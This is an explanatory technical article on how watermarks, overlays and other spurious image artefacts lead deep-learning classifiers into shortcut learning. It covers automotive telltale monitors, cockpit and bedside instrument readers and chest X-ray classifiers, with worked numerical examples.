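# Watermarks, overlays and other spurious visual artefacts that change deep-learning decisions in safety-critical displays

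## What a spurious visual artefact is and why it goes unnoticed

An image-recognition network can give the right answer because of a mark in the corner of the picture. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match images with text, rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the lower left corner. When they pasted a logo onto every test image, the accuracy of a classifier that uses CLIP's output to sort eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

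A network that uses a logo in the margin of a photograph to classify a truck is relying on something that has no bearing on the type of truck. This mistake does little harm in a photo collection, but it can injure someone when the image is a chest X-ray or a row of warning lights on an instrument panel. The usual way of testing a network tends to miss it.

### Terms

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label, called a class, from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody writes down the rule that determines a network's output. Developers collect images with known labels and split them at random into training data and test data. They adjust the numbers until the network's outputs match the labels on the training data. They hold back the test data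 until training is finished, then use it to measure the network's accuracy, which is the share of test images it labels correctly.

An artefact is anything in an image that comes from how the image was made, stored, sent or shown, rather than from the scene. Scanner noise and a date in the corner of a photograph are both artefacts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) is best known for its example of a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag on the photographs. Other artefacts hardly look like marks. The same paper describes a deep network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make a picture square, which was mostly an even blue around aeroplanes.

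A watermark is a visible or invisible mark added to an image to show its ownership, origin or integrity. An overlay is text, symbols or graphics on top of an image, such as a warning icon or a measuring line.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the collected data but not in the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, formally defines it as any correlation between the label and a feature outside the set that a proper solution of the task should use. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The survey's running example is a classifier that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a watery background correlates with the label in the world as well as in the dataset. But if only the waterbird pictures in a collection happen to carry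 a photographer's signature, the signature predicts the label in that collection and has no reason to predict it anywhere else. Artefacts mostly become spurious in this way, through how the data is collected.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. A network that checks whether a warning icon is lit should use the icon, but the icon is spurious for a network that has to find pedestrians in the same picture.

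A shortcut is a decision rule that a network has learned from a spurious correlation in the data. The shortcut is distinct from the correlation because the same pictures do not lead every network to the same rule. Kauffmann and colleagues showed that SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two networks that learned from images by other methods than CLIP, matched the same pair of garbage trucks by the trucks themselves. Some shortcuts do not involve an artefact. For example, a network can misuse the grass behind a cow, which is part of the scene.

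The Clever Hans effect, in which right answers are reached through a shortcut, is named after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. Pfungst, the psychologist who tested him, reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped out numbers on cards correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of those in which he did not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made at the right tap.

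### Three kinds of watermark

The word "watermark" covers marks with quite different purposes, and they pose different problems for a network.

The familiar kind of artefact is the visible ownership mark, such as a photographer's name, an agency's emblem or a seller's web address. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that developers have used to train many networks, contains many pictures with Chinese characters across them. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, measured the effect on 20 standard networks. They stamped a random string of seven characters on a copy of each of 998 ImageNet pictures, then checked whether each network's score for each class separated the stamped copies from the clean ones. They ran this test with Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and with digits.

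Latin letters mainly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", which is reasonable because those objects carry text. Chinese characters had a stronger effect, and they affected classes with no natural link to writing, including "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. Some classes even responded to the absence of the characters. A shift in a class's score does not necessarily change the network's answer. However, Li and colleagues, cited by Bykov and colleagues, found that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images reduced performance by 10.6% on average.

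The position of a visible mark also matters, because software commonly crops a photograph to its centre before passing it to the network. This crop keeps the Chinese watermarks on the "carton" pictures, which generally sit in the middle, but removes web addresses and timestamps near the edge. The supplement to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) gives this as the reason a network is unlikely to use the edge marks as a shortcut. That reason would no longer apply if the crop kept the edges.

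An invisible mark of origin is a pattern of pixel changes too faint for the eye, from which a detector program can recover where an image came from, for example which image generator produced it. Nobody will find such a mark by leafing through the training pictures. That a network could use one is plausible on general grounds: Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, count patterns that people can barely see among the known shortcut features. (The similar term "model watermarking" can mean something else, a mark that a developer builds into the network itself to prove who owns it.)

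An integrity mark is a pattern or code that a display system writes into its own video so that a later stage can check whether the picture arrived unaltered. A mark that is identical in every frame cannot correlate with any class, so it offers no shortcut. It can become a shortcut when it varies with the content of the frame, or when developers pool marked and unmarked recordings that contain different proportions of each class.

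### Accidents and attacks

An incidental artefact gets into the training data without anyone intending to mislead the network. An adversarial perturbation is a pixel change that an attacker computes to make a given model produce a wrong output. A backdoor is a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, that an attacker adds to falsely labelled training images so that the trained network returns the attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger appears.

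With both backdoors and incidental artefacts, the network learns a correlation between an irrelevant feature and a label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* therefore treats a backdoor trigger as a spurious feature that an attacker has planted. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that the trigger is the only thing in a poisoned image that fits its false label, so the network learns to let it override everything else. An incidental artefact nearly always appears alongside genuine signs of the class, so it influences the answer less and is harder to detect. Recognising it as an artefact may require someone who knows the subject of the images.

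### Why test accuracy stays high

A network that relies on an artefact produces no error message and usually labels the test images correctly. Because the data are split at random, the test images come from the same cameras, archives and websites as the training images, so a mark that accompanies a class in the training data also accompanies it in the test data. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the same process generated both sets.

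Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers placed the shapes without regard to this pattern, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three features separated the stars from the moons in the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Accuracy on pictures with that layout therefore cannot show which feature a network uses.

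A network that uses the shortcut may even score higher than one that doesn't. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and a network gets 90% of each right from genuine features. A fifth of the A images, and none of the B images, carry a logo. A second network works like the first, except that it answers A whenever the logo is present. Its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 92%, on class A and still 90% on class B. Overall it scores 91% against 90% for the first, so a developer who keeps the network with the better score will keep the one that uses the shortcut. If that network is then given a batch of B images that all carry the logo, it will get every image wrong.

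Developers choose between versions of a network by a score like this, normally measured on a further set of held-back images called the validation data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that validation accuracy is a poor guide when those images come from the same pool as the training data, since they may contain the same spurious correlation. One of their test sets deliberately reproduces this problem with portraits that have a copyright tag in the bottom right corner, where the tag's opacity correlates with whether the person is smiling.

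A high score on driving images is no more informative. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify whether a street scene contains a car, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on the test set. They then trained a second, simpler network on the same task, whose decisions they could trace to small patches of the image. They collected patches that counted strongly towards "car" in this second network but showed no car, including trash cans and a piece of curb. They report that copying such patches to other places in car-free scenes significantly influenced the first network as well. Trash cans and curbs belong to the scene, so they are not artefacts in the sense used here, but the test accuracy would not have revealed a reliance on artefacts either.

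An average score can also hide an artefact. Kauffmann and colleagues imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when images of the disease were scarce, by merging 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a public online collection. Their classifier scored 88.6% on the test set, averaged over the two classes. It labelled every NIH image correctly, but none of the NIH patients had COVID-19, so a rule that only recognised the archive would have done as well. On the online collection, which is closer to ordinary clinical variety, it labelled 40% of the images without COVID-19 as positive. Kauffmann and colleagues traced the fault to text annotations on the X-rays and noted that anyone who looked only at the overall figure, or did not know that the images came from two sources, could easily have missed it.

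So the fault tends to surface after deployment, when the images change, even if the change is an improvement. In another experiment by the same group, a detector for manufacturing defects missed 4% of the defective items. When the researchers replaced the routine that shrinks each photograph with a better one, which smooths fine detail before shrinking, the detector missed 26%. It had been relying on fine-grained patterns that the cruder routine left in the pictures. This detector used a simple method that compares each photograph with pictures of defect-free items, so its miss rates can't be assumed to apply to deep networks, though a more elaborate detector, PatchCore, also performed somewhat worse after the change.

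Hans had passed a similarly faulty test. Before Pfungst insisted on large blinders, several observers had tested the horse with covers too small to block his view reliably, so the cue was still present. Many of his answers were right, and the observers concluded that he did not need to see the questioner.

### Safety-critical displays

A safety-critical display is a screen that can lead to injury if its content is wrong or misread. The term covers dashboards, cockpit displays and diagnostic screens.

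A neural network may check a car's instrument display by comparing what is on the screen with what should be there. The display includes telltales, small symbols that report the state of the vehicle or warn of a fault. If the network has learned a shortcut, it may pass a frame in which the brake warning is missing, because another part of the frame looks as it did in the correct examples. The driver then sees no warning and has no reason to doubt the display.

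Sometimes a person and a network interpret the same image, as when a radiologist reads an X-ray next to a program's suggested finding. The person can disagree with the network. But people learn to ignore a hospital's label or a line of text at the edge of an image, and someone who no longer notices the label is unlikely to suspect that it led to the network's suggestion.

In both arrangements the image has passed through a display chain, the series of steps from the sensor or the rendering software to the screen. Any step may add an artefact, and a later update to that step may alter or remove the artefact. The network may also receive the image from a different point in the chain than the person does, in which case their images differ slightly.

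## How overlays and watermarks reach safety-critical displays and the networks that check them

The picture from a car's reversing camera picks up both an overlay and a watermark on its way to the driver. A high-speed link carries the video from the camera to the head unit, the computer that also handles functions such as climate control. The head unit then sends the video to the central display. *Advanced methods for safe visualization on automotive displays* (Axmann, Langner and colleagues, 2020), written partly by Mercedes-Benz engineers, describes this chain and its safeguards.

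### From the camera to the panel

The lines that show the driver where the car will go as it reverses are an overlay. In the system that Axmann and colleagues describe, the camera draws them, although the head unit supplies the rest of the screen, because head units do not meet automotive safety standards such as ISO 26262. Any video recorded after that point contains the lines as well as the scene, so they are also in the training data of any network that learns from the recordings.

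The video still has to pass through the head unit, which could freeze or corrupt it. A frozen picture of an empty driveway looks the same as a live one, even if someone has since walked behind the car. To detect this, the serializer, a chip that prepares the camera's video for the link, embeds a watermark in the picture, and the deserializer, its counterpart at the display, checks for it. The watermark keeps changing, so a repeated frame carries an outdated one, and the display electronics can detect that the video is no longer live. The system also uses checksums on the transmitted data, counts frame and bit errors, tests for a damaged line, and compares the video's timing with its specified limits. If any check fails, the display switches off, because a blank screen misleads a driver less than a frozen one.

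Axmann and colleagues describe how the display detects the mark but mention no step that removes it. A network that takes its frames from anywhere after the serializer may therefore receive watermarked pictures, unlike one that reads directly from the image sensor. A developer who trains on one kind of frame and deploys on the other changes the network's input, probably in a way that a person would not notice.

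All of these checks end where the panel turns pixel values into light. Axmann and colleagues built a prototype that also monitors this step, using eight light sensors around the edge of the panel and a row-by-row measurement of the current that drives the pixels. In their simulations, a failed row driver made the red warnings at the bottom of the screen disappear, and a panel that was too bright lost important details of the rear-view picture. The person driving might not notice either fault. The current measurement detected a row-driver failure once it affected more than 20 consecutive lines of a 720-line picture. A network that checks the digital frame before it reaches the panel could not detect these faults, because that frame is correct.

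### Why a checksum fails on a blended icon

An instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel, consists of many small images. Bhargav, Muralidharan and Pande (2023), in *Digital Cluster and Safety Concept on AM62x*, explain how a Texas Instruments processor combines them. Its graphics unit reads images of the dials, needles and background from memory, scales them, rotates the needles to the right angle and merges everything into one frame. A separate processor core can draw the telltales as a layer of their own, which the display hardware lays over the rest.

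The same hardware checks the result with a type of checksum. It reduces all the pixels in a chosen region, such as the square around a telltale, to a 32-bit number and compares this with a stored reference. If even one pixel is wrong, the two numbers almost certainly differ. The hardware can also compare the checksums of successive frames and warn of a possible freeze if they stay the same for a while.

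A stored reference only works if the developer knows the correct pixels in advance. With alpha blending, which makes an icon partly transparent, the correct pixels depend on what lies behind the icon:

output = α × icon + (1 − α) × background

Suppose an icon has an opacity (α) of 0.8 and one of its pixels has a red value of 200. Over a background value of 40, the output is 168. If the map behind the icon scrolls and the background becomes 90, the output is 178. Both frames are correct, but their checksums differ. *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (Bürkle, Oboril and Scholl, 2024) gives the example of a red icon that turns orange over a greenish background. A checksum may flag this as an error unless the reference changes too.

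One workaround is to check the telltale layer before blending. The Texas Instruments hardware can calculate checksums for each input layer as well as for the final frame. A correct layer checksum confirms that the right icon went into the blend, but not that a driver can see it in the final frame, for instance when a red icon lies over a red part of the map. Another workaround is to recalculate the expected checksum in software for every frame. Bürkle and colleagues object that a single wrong pixel, which no driver would notice, would still raise an alarm.

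A less exact comparison tolerates such small deviations. Axmann, Langner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward "Light-to-Light" Protection of Automotive Camera Monitor Systems*, extract features from the picture before and after processing and reject the processed picture if the features differ enough to indicate an unacceptable loss of detail.

Unlike checksums, neural checkers are meant to recognise the content of the picture. Shang-Hung Lin of the chip designer VeriSilicon made an early proposal for them in a 2018 talk, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Utilizing Neural Networks to Validate Display Content in Mission Critical Systems* summarises. Lin argued that pixel-exact matching becomes obsolete as the interfaces in aircraft, cars and industrial equipment grow more elaborate, and that neural networks could find the critical information in a changing picture. The networks would have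 to be small enough to run on a safety-certified microcontroller. Because they learn from examples, they can also learn shortcuts, a risk that checksums do not have.

### How the telltale monitor works

Bürkle and colleagues at Intel built a monitor that classifies each telltale in the finished frame as acceptable or faulty. It reads the frame from the video buffer, looks up where the telltale belongs and cuts out a small square around that place. It passes this crop to ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. They used a pretrained copy and did not retrain it on telltales, so it keeps any sensitivity to artefacts from its original training.

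The monitor uses only the output of the network's first layer, which mostly reflects simple local patterns such as edges and colours. For a crop of 128 × 128 pixels, this output is 64 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. These 16,384 numbers form the feature vector f.

The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Bürkle and colleagues fit it to the feature vectors of correctly drawn telltales only. A transformation T then reduces a new feature vector to its coordinates along the fitted directions, f' = T(f), and the inverse transformation rebuilds a full vector from these coordinates, f'' = T⁻¹(f'). Anything that does not lie along the fitted directions is missing from the rebuilt vector. The length of the difference is the feature reconstruction error:

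FRE = ||f'' − f||

The fitted directions should reproduce a correct telltale with an error close to zero, but a damaged one should contain something they cannot reproduce.

*FRE* (Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for factory inspection. It works because the features of normal images fill only a small part of the available space. In one layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify small photographs, the features had 512 dimensions, but 29 directions captured 99.5% of their variation. Across 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, the method scored 98.4 on average with the best of four networks and 94.1 with ResNet-18. The score is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher error than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50.

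The plain error covers the whole crop, including the background. Bürkle and colleagues therefore work out the error at each position and apply a mask, which keeps only the positions that belong to the shape of the telltale. They also cap the contribution of each position, so that one corrupted bit in the monitor's own calculation cannot dominate the score. With P as the set of positions inside the mask and d_max as the cap, the score becomes:

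FRE = (1/|P|) × √( Σ min{(f''ᵢ − fᵢ)², d_max} ), summed over all i in P

A telltale passes if its score is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 2.1 times the highest score of any correct telltale in a separate set of images. When a telltale should be off, the monitor reverses the comparison, because a low score means that the icon is on the screen.

The monitor can also average the score over, say, the last 60 frames, about one second of video. This filters out brief disturbances, including an overlay that passes over the icon. A lasting fault still shows up, but up to a second late.

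While a telltale is off, the monitor can test itself by processing stored images and comparing the error maps with stored reference maps. This test reveals faults in the computation, but it would miss a shortcut if the reference maps came from the same fitted model, because they would contain the same mistake.

### What the tests covered

Bürkle and colleagues tested six telltales from an open-source instrument cluster. They added a black edge to each one because this makes the method more robust. For each telltale, they fitted the PCA to 4,000 correct images, with the icon at random positions on varied backgrounds, and used another 1,800 images to set the threshold. The final evaluation used 11,700 images per telltale, with 1,300 correct images and 1,300 for each of eight kinds of error. In the faulty images, the icon was missing, too transparent, too large, distorted, incomplete or the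 wrong colour, or it had noisy or erased pixels.

The monitor raised no false alarms. According to the paper's abstract, it also classified all corrupted test patterns correctly, but the results section lists 1,420 degraded telltales that passed. That is about 14% of the faulty images if the count refers to one telltale, and about 2% if it refers to all six. The researchers consider these errors irrelevant because the icons were only slightly too transparent or incomplete and remained easy to recognise. The claim of complete detection depends on this judgement, which is plausible, but they report no test with drivers.

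They also searched for faulty images that the monitor would accept. A genetic algorithm started with 1,000 images with scattered wrong pixels, then repeatedly altered and recombined them to lower their scores. It found no acceptable image in 10,000 generations when a single PCA covered all the features. The closest candidate had begun to look like the real telltale, which suggests that the monitor responds to the icon's shape.

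A faster version of the monitor was easier to deceive. Bürkle and colleagues fitted a separate PCA to each of the 64 grids and found that only 10 of them separated good telltales from bad ones, so a monitor that uses only those could run up to ten times faster. But when an image had to pass only one PCA, the search found one that did within 100 generations, whereas it found none in 10,000 generations when an image had to pass all of them. They suggest the full version for critical telltales, such as a brake failure, and the faster one for indicators such as the high beam.

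None of this tests the monitor against a foreign overlay. No error type adds a line of text, a second icon or a watermark to the crop, and the genetic search began with scattered pixels rather than a graphic. The results are good evidence that the monitor detects a badly drawn icon, but they do not show how it responds when something else appears on or near a correct one.

### A worked example

A calculation with two features instead of 16,384 shows how an overlay could pass. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a reported failure.

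Suppose the correct telltales have an average feature vector of zero and vary along a single principal direction, (0.6, 0.8). One correct telltale has the feature vector (3, 4). Its coordinate along this direction is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3, 4) again, so the error is zero. The error threshold is 0.5. The table compares this telltale with two versions that carry an overlay.

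| Change to the picture | Feature vector f | Coordinate | Rebuilt vector f'' | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | passes |
| Overlay adds (0, 1) | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (3.48, 4.64) | 0.6 | caught |
| Overlay adds (0.6, 0.8) | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | (3.6, 4.8) | 0 | passes |

Both overlays change the feature vector by a length of 1, but the monitor detects only one of them because it measures only the part of a change that lies outside the fitted direction. An overlay that added (6, 8), which is ten times as large, would also have an error of zero. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves the general result that points can lie far from all the normal data and still have no PCA reconstruction error.

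A real overlay changes thousands of features at once and is unlikely to fall exactly along the fitted directions, but part of it may, and that part does not count towards the score. The risk grows with the number of directions in the model. To avoid false alarms on moving maps, a developer has to fit the PCA to many different backgrounds, and the model can then miss faults that resemble the variation among those backgrounds.

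### When every fitting image carries the same overlay

Suppose all the images for the PCA come from a development version of the display that prints a small version number across the telltale. The effect depends on a detail of the software.

PCA normally subtracts the average of the fitting images first. If the version number adds (0, 1) to every feature vector, the average includes that (0, 1). A telltale with the number on it, (3, 5), becomes (3, 4) after the subtraction and has an error of zero. If the finished product doesn't show the number, the correct telltale (3, 4) becomes (3, 3), which has an error of 0.6, and the monitor would reject it because the overlay is missing.

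If the software does not subtract the average, the overlay tends to become one of the fitted directions. The monitor then accepts telltales with or without the number, so no false alarm reveals the problem. It also can no longer detect any other fault that changes the features in the same way. In the example with two features, two directions cover the whole plane, so every picture passes. With thousands of features the loss would be much smaller, but a normal test would not reveal it.

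Other anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and flag anything else, have made related mistakes. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), one such detector gave high scores to the watermark in the lower left corner of horse photographs and low scores to the rest of the picture. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about industrial control data, where contaminated examples in the supposedly normal data distort what a detector treats as normal.

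In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found that such mistakes often come more from the detector's structure than from the data. The structure can prevent the detector from picking up the relevant features, however many examples it gets. They suggest combining different types of detectors so that their weaknesses cancel out.

The mask only partly protects against overlays that do not touch the icon, because Bürkle and colleagues apply it after the PCA has rebuilt the feature vector, and the PCA calculates every rebuilt feature from all the original ones. Suppose the first number in the example describes the telltale and the second the background. An overlay that adds (0, 1) changes only the background, but the rebuilt telltale feature shifts from 3 to 3.48. Masking out the background reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.48, just under the threshold.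 With an overlay twice as strong, the masked error is 0.96, and the monitor rejects an intact telltale.

The mask is also coarse. Each position in a 16 × 16 grid stands for at least 8 × 8 pixels of the crop, so a line that passes close to the icon can still affect the score directly. Because the mask is meant to make the monitor ignore the surroundings, a misleading symbol right next to a correct telltale may well go undetected.

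### Failures in dashboards and cockpits

A search of the preprint server arXiv for work on telltales, cockpits and dashcams found no documented case of an artefact misleading a network that checks or reads a dashboard or cockpit display. The search did not cover news reports, accident investigations or head-up displays, and manufacturers' internal test results would not appear on arXiv. Finding no cases is therefore only weak evidence that such failures are rare.

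*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive by copying a human driver, using images that show both the road and the dashboard. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly, but the network fails on the road because the light only comes on after someone has braked.

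Researchers measured the same effect in video games. In recordings of expert play, they added a number showing the player's previous action, made of a few white pixels in a corner of the picture. They then trained identical networks with and without the number. In Pong, the network that had the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings more accurately, but scored fewer points when it played the game itself. During play, the number showed the network's own last action instead of the expert's. Playing a video game is very different from driving a car, so the result may not carry over.

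The closest case in real vehicle video involves networks that predict accidents from dashcam footage. Many studies use the Car Crash Dataset, in which most of the accident clips are low-quality YouTube videos, while the normal driving clips come from a high-quality research collection. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan (2026), in *VAGNet*, report that many methods score above 99% average precision on this dataset, and think the difference in video quality probably explains these scores, rather than an ability to foresee accidents. They leave the dataset out of their own evaluation, as does *STAGNet* (2025). For two of their other datasets, which contain only accident videos, they cut the normal clips from earlier parts of the same kind of footage, so that a network cannot use picture quality to tell normal clips from accidents.

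Differences in video content are another possible explanation. In *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (2021), one model scored 98.89% on the Car Crash Dataset but only 69.67% on another collection. A test with a smaller sample ruled out dataset size as the main reason, and the paper attributes much of the gap to differences such as the types of accident and how much the vehicles move. Both explanations may be partly right. Compressing all the clips to the same quality and retesting the models would help to separate them.

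### Networks that read instruments

Some networks read a display through a camera instead of receiving the digital frame. *Deep Ensemble for Rotorcraft Attitude Prediction* (2023) describes networks that use cockpit video to estimate a helicopter's attitude, or tilt relative to the horizon. Two of the five cameras film electronic flight displays, and another films the attitude gauge. The approach suits older helicopters because it requires no changes to their electronics.

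A camera pointed at a screen adds a step to the display chain and introduces artefacts of its own. When Axmann and colleagues used a camera to supervise a remote driver's monitor, they had to correct for lens distortion and for moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when the pixel grids of a screen and a camera interfere. Their method also adds a new overlay to the screen, a set of nine grey boxes that the camera uses to check the brightness.

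Hospitals with older equipment have a similar use for cameras. *A Hierarchical Computer Vision Pipeline for Physiological Data Extraction from Bedside Monitors* (2025) describes a system that photographs a patient monitor, corrects the perspective and reads the vital signs. On 6,498 images, some from intensive care units in Vietnam, it scored 99.5% for locating the monitor and 91.5% for locating the fields with the vital signs. These scores don't measure how often it reads the right number. If the system took a heart rate from the wrong field, the value could still look normal in the patient's record.

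Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can in principle read any instrument without special training. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested 18 of them on 1,272 real photographs of 26 types of instrument. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the correct reading in 30.2% of cases. Its accuracy was 80.2% on digital displays, where the task is mostly to read printed digits, and 31.5% on dials. Nearly all the models recognised the unit far more reliably than the value. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs, which the researchers attributed to a bias from its language component. This resembles a shortcut, since the answer hardly depends on where the hands are.

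Newer models still had trouble reading moving gauges in spring 2026. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested two GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models on 54 videos of three instruments. A model passed if its readings followed the true movement closely and had an average error of no more than 5% of the scale. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only for certain movements of one gauge. Many of the other readings stayed constant while the pointer moved, or changed in sudden steps.

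Yet all four models were almost perfect at reading the digital clock that the researchers had overlaid on the videos. That combination would be risky in training data because the gauges move at preset speeds, so the time on the clock largely determines the reading once the starting value and speed are clear. Fu and colleagues did not train any models on the videos. A network trained on them could learn to work out the reading from the clock and ignore the pointer, and it would then give wrong answers when a gauge got stuck.

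## How training makes a network rely on a watermark

The clock on the gauge videos could mislead a network because a training label gives the right answer without showing which part of the picture to use. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* points out that position and shape both solve the training task in the pictures of stars and moons, so there is no reason to expect a network to rely on shape. In practice, networks do tend to rely on one feature more than the other, often the simpler one.

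### What training rewards

During training, a network assigns each class a probability for every image, and a loss function turns these probabilities into a measure of error. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct class. The loss for an image is 0.69 if p is 50% and 0.11 if p is 90%.

The training software then calculates whether slightly increasing each adjustable number in the network would raise or lower the average loss. It shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times on small batches of images. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the numbers in the same way whether they make the network respond to a watermark or to a horse. If watermarked pictures mostly belong to one class, responding to the watermark lowers the loss.

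In an invented example, a network has to sort pictures into two equally common classes, "hazard" and "clear". A mark, such as the logo of one recording device, is on 90% of the hazard pictures and 10% of the clear ones. The pictures also contain a true feature, a real sign of whether there is a hazard, which indicates the correct class 80% of the time. The mark and the true feature are independent within each class.

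The best way to combine independent evidence is to add up log-odds. A hazard picture is nine times as likely to carry the mark as a clear one (0.9/0.1), and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. The mark therefore adds 2.20 to the score for "hazard" when it is present and subtracts 2.20 when it is absent. The corresponding ratio for the true feature is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and its logarithm is 1.39. With m = 1 if the mark is present and −1 if it is absent, and t = 1 if the true feature points to a hazard and −1 if it points to "clear", the score and the probability are:

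score = 2.20 × m + 1.39 × t

probability of hazard = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A simple classifier with these two inputs has its lowest cross-entropy loss at these weights, so training leads to them if it runs long enough. There are four possible combinations.

| Mark | True feature points to | Share of hazard images | Share of clear images | Score | Probability of hazard | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
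| present | hazard | 72% | 2% | 3.6 | 97% | hazard |
| present | clear | 18% | 8% | 0.8 | 69% | hazard |
| absent | hazard | 8% | 18% | −0.8 | 31% | clear |
| absent | clear | 2% | 72% | −3.6 | 3% | clear |

The mark decides the answer in every row because 2.20 outweighs 1.39. The true feature only changes how confident the network is. Accuracy is 90% in both classes, as long as new pictures carry the mark in the same proportions as the training pictures.

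If the mark is removed from every picture, m is always −1 and the score is either −0.8 or −3.6, so the network calls every picture clear. It misses every hazard and its accuracy is 50%, although the true feature alone would give 80%. If the mark appears on every picture instead, the network calls every picture a hazard. Accuracy is again 50%, but every error is a false alarm.

Training pushes a classifier to use the mark as well as the true feature because using both gives the lowest loss. A classifier that ignores the picture has an average loss of 0.69. One that uses only the true feature can reach 0.50, one that uses only the mark 0.33, and one that uses both 0.25, so training rewards the mark more than the true feature.

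The classifier has still learned something about hazards. Among the stripped pictures, those with a visible sign of a hazard score −0.8 and the others −3.6. A developer could therefore bring accuracy back to 80% by moving the threshold from 0 to −2.2, but only if they knew about the mark.

The damage also depends on what else the network has learned. Suppose it can use a second true feature, also right 80% of the time and independent of the rest. When both true features agree, they together contribute 2.77 and outweigh the mark. Accuracy on matching data rises to 93%. On stripped pictures it is 80%, and the network finds 64% of the hazards instead of none. A mark could therefore have little effect on a network that learns many good features during training.

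### Why marks come first

At the start of training, the weights in the example are zero, and every picture gets a probability of 50%. Each weight initially grows at a rate proportional to how much more often its feature is right than wrong, which is 0.8 for the mark (0.9 − 0.1) and 0.6 for the true feature (0.8 − 0.2). The mark's weight therefore grows a third faster at first. As it grows, the error on most pictures shrinks, which slows the growth of the true feature's weight. If the mark's weight has reached 2.20 while the true feature's weight is still zero, the true feature's weight grows 64% more slowly than it would have at the start.

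High contrast makes a network learn to rely on a watermark even faster. If the mark produces internal values that are twice as large, each training step initially changes its weight by twice as much, and each change in that weight has twice the effect on the score. The mark's influence on the answer therefore grows four times as fast at first. Real networks rescale their internal values, so they won't follow this rule exactly.

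The network also learns a logo more easily because it looks the same each time, so every marked picture changes the same weights in the same direction. Horses vary in pose, colour and size, so the changes from different photographs partly cancel until the network has built up features that fit most of them.

Ordinary training tends to find simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces that a classifier's boundary between two classes needs for the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. A simpler feature needs fewer pieces.

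For their main image experiment, they joined a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph into one picture. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four standard networks trained on 50,000 such pictures all reached 100% accuracy. The photographs alone would have been nearly sufficient, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% when given only the photographs.

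The researchers then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the pictures. Shuffling the digits removed all connection between the networks' scores and the class, but shuffling the photographs hardly changed the scores. A zero above a truck got the same confident answer as a zero above a car, so the networks had learned nothing usable about the vehicles. This is worse than the invented example, where the true feature kept its weight of 1.39, because no threshold would restore the lost accuracy here.

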